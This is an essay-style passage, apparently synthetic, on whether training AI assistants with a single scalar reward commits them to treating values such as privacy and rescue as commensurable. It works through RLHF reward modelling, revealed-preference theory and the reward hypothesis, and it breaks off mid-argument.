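# Whether scalar training commits an AI policy to value commensurability

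## What commensurability means, and where a number enters training

Companies that build AI assistants want them to help the person who asks, keep other people's secrets, tell the truth and avoid harm, and these aims conflict in ordinary cases. Yet the usual way of training an assistant reduces all the feedback on a response to one number, which is higher for better responses. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about whether different values have a common measure. Does an assistant trained on a single score treat privacy, safety and helpfulness as amounts of the same thing? The answer depends on what a common measure is and on which part of the training process the question is about.

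### Values and options

Two values are commensurable if one unit can measure amounts of both. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, traces the word to a term Aristotle used for a discovery of the Pythagoreans. They found that the side and diagonal of a square could not both be measured on a single scale of the numbers they recognized. The real numbers later provided such a scale, so the original example no longer holds, but the concept remained in use.

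If pleasure and fairness shared a unit on a scale with a true zero, as lengths do, it would make sense to call the fairness of a progressive tax three times as valuable as the pleasure of a slice of blueberry pie. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang 2013) gives this example and distinguishes weak incommensurability, on which no single unit measures all values, from strong incommensurability, on which no two values share a unit. Even the weak version is a problem for cost-benefit analysis, which needs to measure lives and dollars on one scale.

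Options are the things a chooser picks between, such as a law, a career, or a reply to a question. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Options can be comparable even when the values behind them lack a common unit, as an example from Chang shows. Suppose no unit measures both justice and mercy. A state's policy of proportional punishment is just, and a parking attendant's decision not to write someone a ticket is merciful. The policy still does more for the state's political legitimacy than the attendant's decision does, so the two options can be compared.

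"Political legitimacy" matters in the example because it names the respect in which the options are compared. Chang holds that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration. Two options may be easy to compare in one respect and impossible to compare in another.

If values share a common unit, anyone could total the value of each option and see which total is larger or whether they are equal. Options that nobody could rank even with full information would therefore show that the values at stake have no common unit. But being able to rank options doesn't show that the values have one, so an assistant that always ranks one reply above another has not necessarily put privacy and safety on one scale.

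Writers disagree about how to use "incommensurable" and "incomparable." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Andersson and Hsieh revised in June 2025, calls two *options* "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good. It keeps "incomparable" for the narrower case in which no positive relation of value holds between the options. An older edition of the entry applied "incommensurable" to values and "incomparable" to options. This report keeps the older division because confusing the two leads to mistakes in the dispute about AI training.

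### Gaps, ties and the small-improvement test

A person or a machine may fail to rank two options whatever the truth about their value, so choosers' preferences need separate terms. A chooser's preferences are complete if, of any two options, the chooser prefers one or ranks both as equal. They are incomplete if there is a preferential gap, meaning a pair of options where the chooser prefers neither and does not rank them as equal. Cailloux and Destercke (2018) observe in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* that work on the preferences of people and of artificial agents often assumes completeness.

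The assumption is convenient because it helps us represent preferences with numbers. Suppose preferences are complete and also transitive, meaning that a chooser who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, ranks x at least as high as z. Then all the options fall into one order, ties allowed. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) explains that a utility function u can represent that order, with u(x) > u(y) exactly when the chooser prefers x to y, and u(x) = u(y) when the two tie.

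Gaps and ties look the same to an observer because in both cases the chooser has no favorite. An example helps to tell them apart. An assistant at a public body holds a record of one person's location, and rescuers ask for it. The assistant can release the record (A), release it with one irrelevant detail removed (A+), or withhold it (B). Reviewers all rank A+ above A, because the rescuers still get everything they need and the person loses slightly less privacy. But they do not find A better than B, B better than A, or the two equal, and they report the same about A+ and B.

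The small-improvement test shows that these reviewers have a gap:

1. The reviewers compare A with B and prefer neither. That leaves a tie or a gap.
2. Suppose it is a tie.
3. The reviewers prefer A+ to A.
4. By transitivity, whatever they prefer to A they must also prefer to anything tied with A. So they should prefer A+ to B.
5. They do not. The supposition was false, and the reviewers have a gap between A and B.

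If removing the detail had led the reviewers to favour release, that would have been consistent with a tie but would not have proved one, because a big enough improvement can also make an option better when there was a gap in the ranking. This is why the argument requires a *small* improvement. The argument predates the debate about AI by decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds a hint of it in Leonard Savage's work of 1954 and a full version, credited to Howard Raiffa, in a 1958 paper by Duncan Luce. The best-known version is Joseph Raz's, in which someone is choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career would still not be the better choice.

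Not everyone accepts what the test is supposed to show about value. One objection is that the reviewers may just lack a fact, such as how long the person can hold out, and one option is better all along. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, replies with the example of Sartre's student, who is torn between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even if he knew precisely how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare, the choice would still be hard. John Broome and others attribute the difficulty to vagueness. They argue that "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and that A and B may be one of them. Chang thinks some such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and she counts options on a par as comparable.

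This dispute matters less for training than one might expect. The reviewers' verdicts are the data, and whatever explains those verdicts, no scoring can reproduce them. If A+ gets a higher number than A, then B's number must be lower than A+'s, higher than A's, or both. Either way, the numbers rank B against an option that the reviewers declined to rank it against.

### From comparisons to a score

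The classic method for training an assistant on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. After a model's initial training on text, developers now use RLHF alongside instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. The preference stage is the one that matters for the location record, because no program can verify that withholding it was right.

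A rater sees a prompt and two responses and marks the preferred one. Many data sets keep just the winner and the loser. Some allow ties. *RENEW* (2026), which applies preference learning to environment models rather than language models, describes a coding with one label for preferring each response and 0.5 for "equally preferred". Neither format has a label for incomparable responses, so a rater who sees a pair that way must pick one, call it a tie if the format allows ties, or skip the pair.

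Developers then fit the reward model, a network r that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number. The link between its numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left-hand side is the chance that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂. Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a lead of 1 means 73 percent and a lead of 2 means 88 percent. To fit the model, developers adjust the network until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives the quantity to minimize, with y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other:

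$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

All this assumes that raters' preferences come from a reward function. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), preferences are "assumed to reflect a latent reward function", and *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) likewise assumes that the annotator uses an unknown reward function. If a rater has no such function, the fitting still produces scores.

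If each of the three comparisons in the location record is entered once, A+ is preferred to A, and B is tied with each of them because the form offers nothing closer to the truth. B's score can be set at 0 because only differences between scores count. The loss is then smallest when A+ scores about 0.76 and A about −0.76. These scores imply that a rater would prefer A+ to B 68 percent of the time, and B to A equally often, though no reviewer expressed either preference. In a real reward model, thousands of other comparisons would change these three scores, but B would still have a score and therefore a place in the order.

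The calculation would come out the same if the reviewers had settled B's two comparisons by tossing coins and the coins had split evenly, or if half of them firmly favored privacy and half firmly favored the rescuers. An even split contributes the same amount to the training loss as a tie. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) accordingly describes the fitted score as a function whose pairwise probabilities approximate those of a population. The difference between two scores therefore measures how dependably raters choose one response over another, not how much better that response is. If 99 out of 100 raters notice that A+ improves on A, the two scores will end up about 4.6 apart, however trivial the improvement.

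The policy comes last. This is the assistant's rule for responding, which assigns a probability to every possible response to every prompt. Developers train it to maximize

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

that is, the average score of the responses that the policy π produces, minus a penalty for straying from a reference policy. The reference is normally the model as it stood after instruction tuning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the score is, as Lambert puts it, "at best a proxy objective", and a policy that pursues it without restraint over-optimizes: the score keeps rising after the responses have stopped getting better.

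The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reference policy gives A, A+ and B a third each and β is 1, the best policy releases the trimmed record 59 percent of the time, withholds it 28 percent of the time and releases the full record 13 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, it releases the trimmed record more than 99.9 percent of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* makes the general point that a small difference in score can shift a lot of probability when the policy is only loosely tied to the reference, so policy training magnifies errors that looked minor in the reward model.

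The raters, the reward model and the policy differ over the same record. The raters' ranking has a gap. The reward model has a strict order, with A+ over B and B over A. The policy has only probabilities, and 59 percent against 28 might reflect a preference or might be left over from the reference model. So nobody can infer a property of the policy directly from the raters or the reward model. "The reward was one number" is true of the reward model by construction, but developers normally set that model aside once training ends, and the dispute is over what the policy has taken from it.

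### Four readings of commitment

People who claim or deny that scalar training commits a policy to commensurable values have had at least four different things in mind.

1. *A number can represent the policy.* An analyst can write down a scoring function under which whatever the assistant does with the location record counts as best.
2. *The policy ranks all options completely.* The assistant prefers A to B, or prefers B to A, or ranks them as exact equals, in which case removing the irrelevant detail would tip it towards release.
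3. *The policy trades values at a constant exchange rate.* The assistant discloses one more personal detail whenever doing so adds two percentage points to the chance of rescue, whoever the person is and whoever is asking.
4. *The policy computes one common quantity internally.* Somewhere in the network, privacy and rescue both feed into a single quantity, and its size settles whether the record goes out.

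Being representable by a number is a very weak property, since some scoring function exists for any policy. It also implies nothing about psychology. Wang illustrates this with the shopper of economic theory, who takes three apples and four oranges when five apples and two oranges cost no more. A utility function is any assignment of numbers that ranks the chosen bundle higher, and the numbers need not measure an inner sensation. A complete ranking is a stronger property because it rules out gaps like the reviewers', but it still implies nothing about units, as Chang's parking ticket example showed.

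Commensurable values would show up in behavior as a constant exchange rate. David Wiggins, as reported in the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, calls two values incommensurable if there is "no general way" in which they trade off across the whole range of choices. Engineers build a general way into some machines. In Wang's example, a self-driving car's planner picks its path by minimizing a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress and the like. In a sum w₁v₁ + w₂v₂, making up for the loss of one unit of the first value always takes w₁/w₂ units of the second, whether the car is on an empty road or outside a school.

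Preference training need not contain a sum like that. Raters judge whole responses, and the network r can weigh privacy heavily for one prompt and lightly for the next. A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, uses Chang's distinction to argue that developers should ask raters which response is better with respect to, say, benefiting humanity, rather than score helpfulness and harmfulness separately and then combine the scores. It seems right that judging the whole response requires no unit common to both values. But the proposal assumes that the responses are comparable in the chosen respect, and its example, a request for help with building a bomb, is an easy one. In the case of the location record, the reviewers cannot make that comparison.

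The claim about a common quantity concerns mechanism, and either it or the claim about exchange rates can be true without the other. A policy might trade at a constant rate because it has memorized many cases, without computing any shared quantity. Another might compute a shared quantity but weigh its inputs differently from case to case, so that no constant rate appears. Henry Richardson, in a distinction the older encyclopedia entry also reports, separates strong commensurability, where one common value ranks the options in every conflict, from weak commensurability, where each conflict has some value that ranks its options, possibly a different one each time. A network that used one measure for location records and another for medical records would resemble the weak kind. However, Richardson's theses are about what is valuable, and a network could compute a common quantity even if privacy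 and rescue had no common value.

Each reading of commensurability also needs its own kind of evidence. A proof can establish that a number represents the policy. Testing for completeness requires experiments that look for gaps in the policy's choices. Testing for a constant exchange rate requires checking whether the policy trades one value for another at the same rate across many situations. To find a common quantity, researchers have to look inside the network.

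## The case that a training score adds nothing beyond choice

When the rescuers ask for the location record, the assistant will release it, trim it, withhold it or stall, whatever its developers trained it on. Stalling has much the same effect as withholding. One answer to the worry about scalar training is that the assistant has to choose anyway, so if a number can describe any sensible pattern of choices, training on a number seems to add no new requirement.

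### The argument and who comes close to it

1. A policy must act. For every prompt it gives some response, or a probability to each of several, even when the values at stake conflict.
2. Developers have reason to want consistent choices, whether they train with a score, with written rules or by imitation. An assistant that favors release in one set of options and withholding in another, when nothing relevant has changed, is merely erratic.
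3. If a policy's choices are consistent, there is a number that it always maximizes.
4. So any policy worth having already maximizes a number.
5. Training on a scalar reward asks a policy to maximize a number.
6. So scalar training asks for nothing that acting well did not already require. If settling conflicts between privacy and rescue commits anyone to a common measure, the commitment comes from having to choose.

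The argument in this form is a reconstruction, but prominent researchers in reinforcement learning hold views close to it. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimizes hunger needs perception to find good nuts, memory to find them again and social cunning to stop other squirrels from stealing them. A single reward, they write, can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". They also hold that a designer can encode any behavior by choosing a reward to induce it, but they treat that as the easy part. Their own hypothesis, which they call "much stronger", is that abilities arise from maximizing rewards that nobody chose for the purpose. The paper is therefore about abilities, and its support for the argument above is only a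 passing remark.

Richard Sutton, one of its four authors, comes closer to making this case. In AIhub's 2021 interview *What is AI?*, he said that an intelligent agent has to have a goal and that reward is the modern way to formulate one. He added that reward is enough to specify the problem, not to solve it. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, who work on agents that receive a separate reward for each objective, report in a forum post that Sutton responded to a talk they gave in 2015 by saying "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". We have this remark only secondhand, without his reasons. It would make sense if he thought that an agent with several objectives must eventually rank its options in a single order.

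### Consistent choices maximize a number

Economists have proved a version of the third premise, in a result that goes back to Kenneth Arrow (1959) and Amartya Sen (1971). Take a finite set of options, and call any non-empty selection from it a menu. Suppose we know which one or more options a chooser is willing to choose from every menu. Suppose also that the chooser is willing to choose x from some menu that contains y. The weak axiom of revealed preference then requires that, from any menu containing both, the chooser is willing to choose y only if it is also willing to choose x. If the axiom holds, each option can be assigned a number u such that the chooser is willing to choose exactly the options with the highest u on the menu.

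In the proof, x ranks at least as high as y if the chooser is willing to choose x from the menu {x, y}.

1. The chooser must choose something from {x, y}. So x ranks at least as high as y, or y at least as high as x, or both.
2. Suppose x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. The chooser must also choose something from {x, y, z}. If it is willing to choose z there, the axiom makes it willing to choose y, and if it is willing to choose y, the axiom makes it willing to choose x. Either way it is willing to choose x.
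3. Since it is willing to choose x with z on the menu, it cannot be willing to choose only z from {x, z}. So x ranks at least as high as z, and the ranking is transitive.
4. Let u(x) be the number of options that x ranks at least as high as. By another application of the axiom, the options with the highest u on any menu are the ones that the chooser is willing to choose.

To apply this to an assistant that responds probabilistically, we need a convention for which responses it is "willing" to give. For example, we might say it is willing to give its most probable responses, and create menus by listing the permitted responses in the prompt.

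Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number cannot represent every way of pursuing several objectives. Part of their case concerns weighted sums. For example, withholding a record might score 10 for privacy and 0 for rescue, releasing it 0 and 10, and a compromise 4 and 4. No weights that add up to one select the compromise, because it always totals 4 while the better of the two extremes totals at least 5. This limit applies to weighted sums but not to all single-number ratings, since rating each response by the lower of its two scores puts the compromise first.

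They also say that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering, which puts one value strictly first and uses the other only to break ties. This is true for some sets of options but not others. Suppose an office puts privacy first, and grades privacy from 0 to 10 and the chance of rescue from 0 to 100, both in whole numbers. Then 1,000 times the privacy grade plus the rescue grade gives exactly the office's order. Now suppose privacy can take any value on a continuous scale, and that some scalar u represents the order. At each level of privacy, u must score an option with a high chance of rescue above one with a low chance, which leaves an interval between the two scores. Intervals for different levels of privacy cannot overlap, because u must score every option with more privacy above every option with less. Each interval must also contain a fraction. But there are more levels of privacy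 than there are fractions, so no such u exists.

An assistant's responses are finite strings of text, so they can all be put in a numbered list. Any complete and transitive ranking of the items on such a list, including a lexicographic ranking, has a numerical representation. The objection therefore does not refute the third premise for an assistant that ranks texts, but it applies again once the assistant has to rank gambles.

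### Every policy maximizes some reward

Consistency turns out not to matter if all we want is some reward that a policy maximizes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that every policy is optimal for some reward function, as a side result in a study of when pursuing the wrong reward does damage. Their construction looks at which actions the policy π ever takes in a situation s, and penalizes the rest:

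$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \pi(a \mid s) > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy never takes a penalized action, so its total reward is 0, and no policy can get more than 0. An assistant that can see the date and releases records only on even-numbered days is optimal for a reward built this way.

Skalse and colleagues note that other policies may be optimal for the same reward. Any policy that avoids the actions that π avoids does equally well, and π is the only optimum if it is deterministic. A language model gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so it has some chance of giving any response unless developers cut off the improbable words. The construction then assigns 0 to every response, and every policy maximizes the reward, including the assistant's.

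The RLHF objective, with its penalty of weight β for straying from a reference policy, yields a closer fit. Let π be any policy with full support, meaning that it gives every response some probability, and let the reference policy have full support too. Define a reward from the two:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A response gets a positive score if π gives it more often than the reference policy does, and a negative score if π gives it less often. Now let q be any policy at all, and work out how well it does on the training objective with this reward:

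$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \log\frac{q}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, \pi]$$

The reference policy cancels out. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. So under this reward, unlike the reward of zeros, π does better than every other policy.

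With β at 1, the earlier calculation for the location record gave a best policy that chooses the trimmed release 59 percent of the time, withholding 28 percent and the full release 13 percent. From these probabilities, the formula gives scores of about 0.58, −0.18 and −0.94. These are the reward model's original scores of 0.76, 0 and −0.76, each lowered by 0.18, and lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the best policy. So the derivation recovers the reward when the policy came from one.

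The algebra that recovers a reward from a policy π works even if π was never trained on one. Suppose a programmer writes an assistant that withholds the record 90 percent of the time if the person's surname begins with a letter from A to M, and 10 percent of the time otherwise. With an even reference and β at 1, withholding scores 0.59 for the first group and −1.61 for the second. The assistant is the unique optimum for a reward that favors privacy for people called Abbott and penalizes it for people called Young. Even a model with no preference training gets a reward, which is zero for every response if the model serves as its own reference.

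The implicit reward also depends on the analyst's choice of β and reference policy. Even when the policy's behavior stays the same, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the scores to a tenth of their size, and changing the reference policy can reverse the order of two responses.

### Consistency brings in completeness

These results create a problem for the argument's use of "maximizes a number." The revealed-preference theorem makes the phrase testable, because once an analyst has worked out u from choices between pairs, u predicts what the chooser will do on every larger menu, and those predictions can fail. But this testable content comes from the weak axiom, which already includes completeness.

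Suppose an assistant is willing to choose either A (release the full record) or B (withhold it), and chooses A+ (release the trimmed record) over A. By the theorem, A and B have the same u and A+ has a higher one, so the assistant must choose A+ over B. Under the axiom, every case of being willing to choose either option therefore behaves like a tie in the small-improvement test. The reviewers' verdicts did not follow that pattern, so an assistant that was willing to choose either option wherever the reviewers had no preference would break the axiom, and its choices from a menu of all three options would reveal this. It could satisfy the axiom by settling such cases with some fixed order, but that order would have to come from something other than the reviewers' preferences or the need to act.

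Defenders of the axiom usually try to show that acting well requires it by describing a chooser who breaks it and comes to harm. Suppose the assistant's draft decision is A+. It has no preference between A+ and B, so it switches to B when someone suggests it. It has no preference between B and A either, so it then switches to A, which it ranks below A+. But the assistant can avoid this loss by keeping track of the options it has given up and refusing anything it ranks below one of them. To do this, it needs to know that A+ is better than A, but it doesn't need to rank either against B.

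The alternative is to drop consistency and rely on the rewards that anyone can construct from a finished policy. These rewards need no comparison between menus. If one prompt offers two responses and another offers three, the analyst can treat them as separate situations and score the responses afresh in each. But such rewards rule out almost no behavior. The construction by Skalse and colleagues excludes no policy, and the implicit reward excludes only policies that never give some response that the reference policy might give. Since such rewards can be constructed for both the surname policy and a conscientious one, their existence doesn't show that the two policies have anything interesting in common.

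So the third premise is either substantive and assumes what it was meant to establish, or it is nearly empty. I don't think any reading in between supports the original conclusion.

Rewards are much more limited when they must order several policies than when they must only make one policy optimal. Skalse and colleagues consider an environment with two states and two actions, in which the action determines the next state. It has four deterministic policies, which can be strictly ordered in 24 ways. Each policy is optimal for some reward, but only 12 of the 24 orderings come from any reward.

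### What the reward hypothesis requires

Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is older than *Reward is enough* and distinct from it, is that we can think of everything we mean by goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a scalar signal that an agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues asked exactly when a goal fits this description. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. They prove that a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, together with a discount factor, represents these preferences if and only if five axioms hold.

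1. Completeness, applied to gambles.
2. Transitivity, applied to gambles too.
3. Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and some third thing is at least as good as the same gamble with B in A's place, and conversely.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the event.

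Completeness is the axiom that excludes gaps, as Bowling and colleagues explicitly say. They distinguish gaps from ties and cite Chang on justice and mercy. They also point out that Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962, so it is possible to reason about goals without the axiom.

The theorem's requirement that preferences be complete applies both to an agent's own goals and to those of a designer who wants an agent to pursue them. In the case of the location record, the reviewers are in the designer's position, and no reward can represent the gap in their preferences. Developers who train on a reward anyway must fill that gap, which the reviewers did not have to do in order to act.

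Some ways of respecting two values leave no gaps in the ranking of options but violate other axioms. For example, an office might want the highest chance of rescue, on condition that it discloses no more than two personal details on average. Disclosing two details gives a 60 percent chance of rescue, disclosing three gives 80 percent and disclosing none gives 20 percent. The office prefers two details to three, because three breaks the limit. A coin flip between two details and none averages one detail and a 40 percent chance of rescue. A coin flip between three details and none averages one and a half details and a 50 percent chance. Both gambles are within the limit, so the office now prefers the one with three details, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure and show that such constrained goals can violate continuity too.

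Putting privacy strictly first also conflicts with continuity. Suppose two options protect privacy equally well but one offers a better chance of rescue, and a third protects privacy less. Any gamble with even a small chance of the third option has lower expected privacy protection than the first two, so it ranks below both. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one, but no such gamble exists. The lexicographic objection is therefore stronger here than it was for finite texts.

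The fifth axiom rules out certain concerns about fairness. Suppose two identical requests arrive, and the office would accept releasing both records or withholding both, but not releasing only one. Its preference on the second request then depends on how it answered the first, and the axiom does not allow an earlier event to reverse a preference. But the axiom is needed only for rewards with no memory. Bowling and colleagues observe that the first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. Within a single conversation, an RLHF reward model takes the whole prompt and response as input, so completeness, independence and continuity are more relevant to it than the fifth axiom.

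*The Reward Hypothesis is False* goes further, arguing that some multi-objective, risk-averse and "modal" tasks are natural to describe but impossible to express with any memoryless scalar reward. This is compatible with the proof that every policy is optimal for some reward, because expressing a goal involves more than finding a reward for a policy that already exists. A defender of the reward hypothesis could reply that goals which break the axioms are irrational. That reply has some appeal for cyclical preferences, but much less for the reviewers, who decline to rank two options they have examined carefully.

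### What survives of the argument

A defender can accept all this and still make a smaller claim, that if every policy is optimal for some reward, the mere existence of such a reward does not set scalar training apart. Critics who argue that an assistant treats privacy and rescue as amounts of one thing because it maximizes a number would have to say the same about the surname policy, about an assistant that copies human officials, and about the officials themselves. This leaves open whether being representable by a number ever amounts to a commitment.

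This reply is good, and the critics' own proposals support it. Vamplew and colleagues concede in their forum post that an agent with separate rewards also turns them into a scalar in order to act. It does so internally, after receiving the separate rewards, whereas a conventional agent receives a total that someone else has computed. They object that an agent that has seen only the total must learn again from new rewards when people's priorities change, while one that has seen the parts can adapt much faster. That objection doesn't depend on whether a number can represent the final behavior, so a representation theorem cannot refute it.

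The theorem also cannot show that scalar training is harmless. Acting requires at most that some number fit the policy. Developers train on a particular number, which they fit to particular raters' judgments before the finished policy exists. The implicit reward and the construction by Skalse and colleagues both derive a reward from a finished policy, so we cannot use either to predict what a given reward will do to a policy during training. If the developers had used a reward model that scored withholding above both kinds of release, the assistant would still have had to answer the rescuers, but training would have pushed it toward a different answer.

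## The case that training on one score imposes a common measure

Developers fit scores to people's judgments of responses, and those scores rank two responses even when people decline to. Critics of scalar training base their case on this. An assistant has to give the rescuers some answer because it has to act, but nobody has to have decided beforehand how much privacy a rescue is worth.

### What a score takes for granted

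Ruth Chang argues in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (2021) that AI treats values as quantities like length or weight, which come in units. But no unit, she says, measures both the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding one's newborn. She also objects that AI allows for only two possibilities in a decision, that one option is better or that they are equally good and a coin can settle it. This leaves out options that are on a par, where neither is better but they aren't equally good either. Finally, Chang argues that developers treat values as something to discover by observing people, although people partly create their values by choosing. One person gives up fancy meals to make use of an artistic talent, while another puts up with drudgery for a big house and garden. Chang holds that watching their behavior won't uncover exactly what each has committed to.

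The complaint about units and the complaint about parity need different evidence, and Chang's essay doesn't identify which part of a learning system does the measuring. Wang agrees that current AI cannot recognize hard choices, but criticizes Chang and the philosopher Bryce Goodman for not specifying which kind of AI they mean and for overlooking language models.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) considers developers who treat helpfulness, honesty and so on as features of a response and define a utility function over them. The function combines several distinct judgments into one number. Using that number to represent a person's overall judgment assumes that the person's values are always commensurable in some way and that the resulting preferences are complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is sometimes false, and they cite experiments that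 found incomplete preferences in people. For example, someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom may run out of reasons before they can rank the two. Even when people do settle on a trade-off, the number doesn't record their reasons for it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose modeling human decisions in three stages, in which people evaluate, commensurate, and then decide. For the location record, one evaluation procedure would rank the responses by privacy and another by the chance of rescue. A commensuration procedure would combine these rankings as far as the reviewers' reasons allow, placing A+ (the trimmed release) above A (the full release) and leaving B (withholding) unranked against either. The decision procedure would then pick A+ or B. They offer this as a description of people,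 not a design for AI, but it shows how someone can act while some options remain unranked after commensuration, whereas a scalar reward leaves none unranked at that stage.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that a designer who writes down a memoryless reward forces the goal to obey the five axioms of the reward hypothesis, even if it didn't before. One of these axioms, completeness, requires that any two options be comparable, so they conclude that a reward can't encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable items. They ask what currency could measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast. They don't want to abandon rewards, but they want designers to know what they give up by using one.

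The theorem implies the part of this conclusion about incomparability, but not the part about incommensurability. Someone could prefer every walk on the beach to every breakfast, and have complete preferences, without any common unit for measuring the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' phrase "commensurable in some way" is similarly imprecise, since it could mean anything from a ranking to a unit. So these arguments show that a designer who uses a scalar reward must supply a complete ranking. How much that matters depends on what ranks the options that people left unranked, which in preference training is the fitting procedure.

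### A preference that no rater had

Suppose every rater prefers A+ to A, but raters split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B. Each pair comes up equally often. A short calculation gives the Bradley-Terry scores for these preferences.

Let B score 0, as before. Swapping A+ with A and reversing every verdict leaves the data unchanged, so the best scores for A+ and A lie equally far above and below B. Call them s/2 and −s/2, where s is the distance between A+ and A. The loss for one round of the three comparisons is

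$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log\sigma(s) - \log\sigma(s/2) - \log\sigma(-s/2)$$

The first term comes from the unanimous comparison, and the other two from the even splits. The loss is smallest where its derivative is zero, which gives

$$\sigma(s) + \sigma(s/2) = 1.5$$

The left side is A+'s expected number of wins under the fitted model in a round of two comparisons, one against A and one against B. The right side is its actual average number of wins per round, since it always beat A and beat B half the time. The solution is s ≈ 1.513, which gives the earlier scores of about 0.76 for A+ and −0.76 for A.

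The scores match each response's total wins but not the individual verdicts. They understate the raters' one preference and add two that the raters don't have. The table also shows what happens when developers collect the same verdicts in different proportions.

| Comparison | Raters | Fitted: all pairs equally common | Fitted: A+ against A ten times as common | Fitted: each of B's pairs ten times as common |
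|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 100% | 82% | 97% | 58% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 68% | 84% | 54% |
| B over A | 50% | 68% | 84% | 54% |

How strongly the model favors the trimmed release over withholding therefore depends on how often developers asked about the irrelevant detail, and that frequency is unrelated to the worth of privacy or rescue.

The scores also depend on which responses developers choose to compare. Suppose they add B+, which withholds the record but explains the refusal more clearly. Every rater prefers B+ to B, and raters split evenly on B+ against A and against A+. If all six pairs are equally common, A+ and B+ get the same score, and A and B share a lower one. Adding B+ has therefore moved plain withholding (B) from above full release (A) to level with it, though no rater has changed their mind about either.

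Policy training then uses these scores. With only the original three responses, the KL-penalized objective multiplies the reference model's odds of A+ over B by e^(0.76/β), which is about 4.5 when β is 0.5 and about 1,900 when β is 0.1. Suppose the reference model withholds the record nine times as often as it releases the trimmed version. When β is 0.5, the best policy still withholds it about twice as often. When β is 0.1, the best policy releases the trimmed version more than 200 times as often as it withholds the record. The proportions in the table matter even more here. At β = 0.1, the odds of A+ over B rise about fivefold if B's pairs are ten times as common, and about 18 million times if the pair of A+ and A is ten times as common. These factors describe the best policy under the objective, and a training run that stops early will usually change the odds less.

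If the developers had never generated A+, A and B would have had equal scores, and training would not have changed the odds between them. Adding A+, the trimmed version, pushes the policy toward disclosure, which would be right only if the raters had ranked A and B as equal.

The score therefore imposes a common measure of a kind. Its unit, the log-odds of a rater's preference, is the same for every response to every prompt, and a single value of β converts it into changes in probability for all of them. But the score measures whole responses, and it would put privacy and rescue on one scale only if each had a fixed weight. A network that reads the whole prompt can vary the weights. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes the stronger charge that collapsing several objectives into a weighted sum assumes that values are linear and compensate for one another, which it calls the "scalar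 fallacy". A weighted sum does assume this, but a reward model that learned from judgments of whole responses need not contain one.

### Why a better reward model would not help

More comparisons or a larger network might seem likely to remove the distortion. A result from Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, shows otherwise. Whatever the scores, the differences around any three responses cancel:

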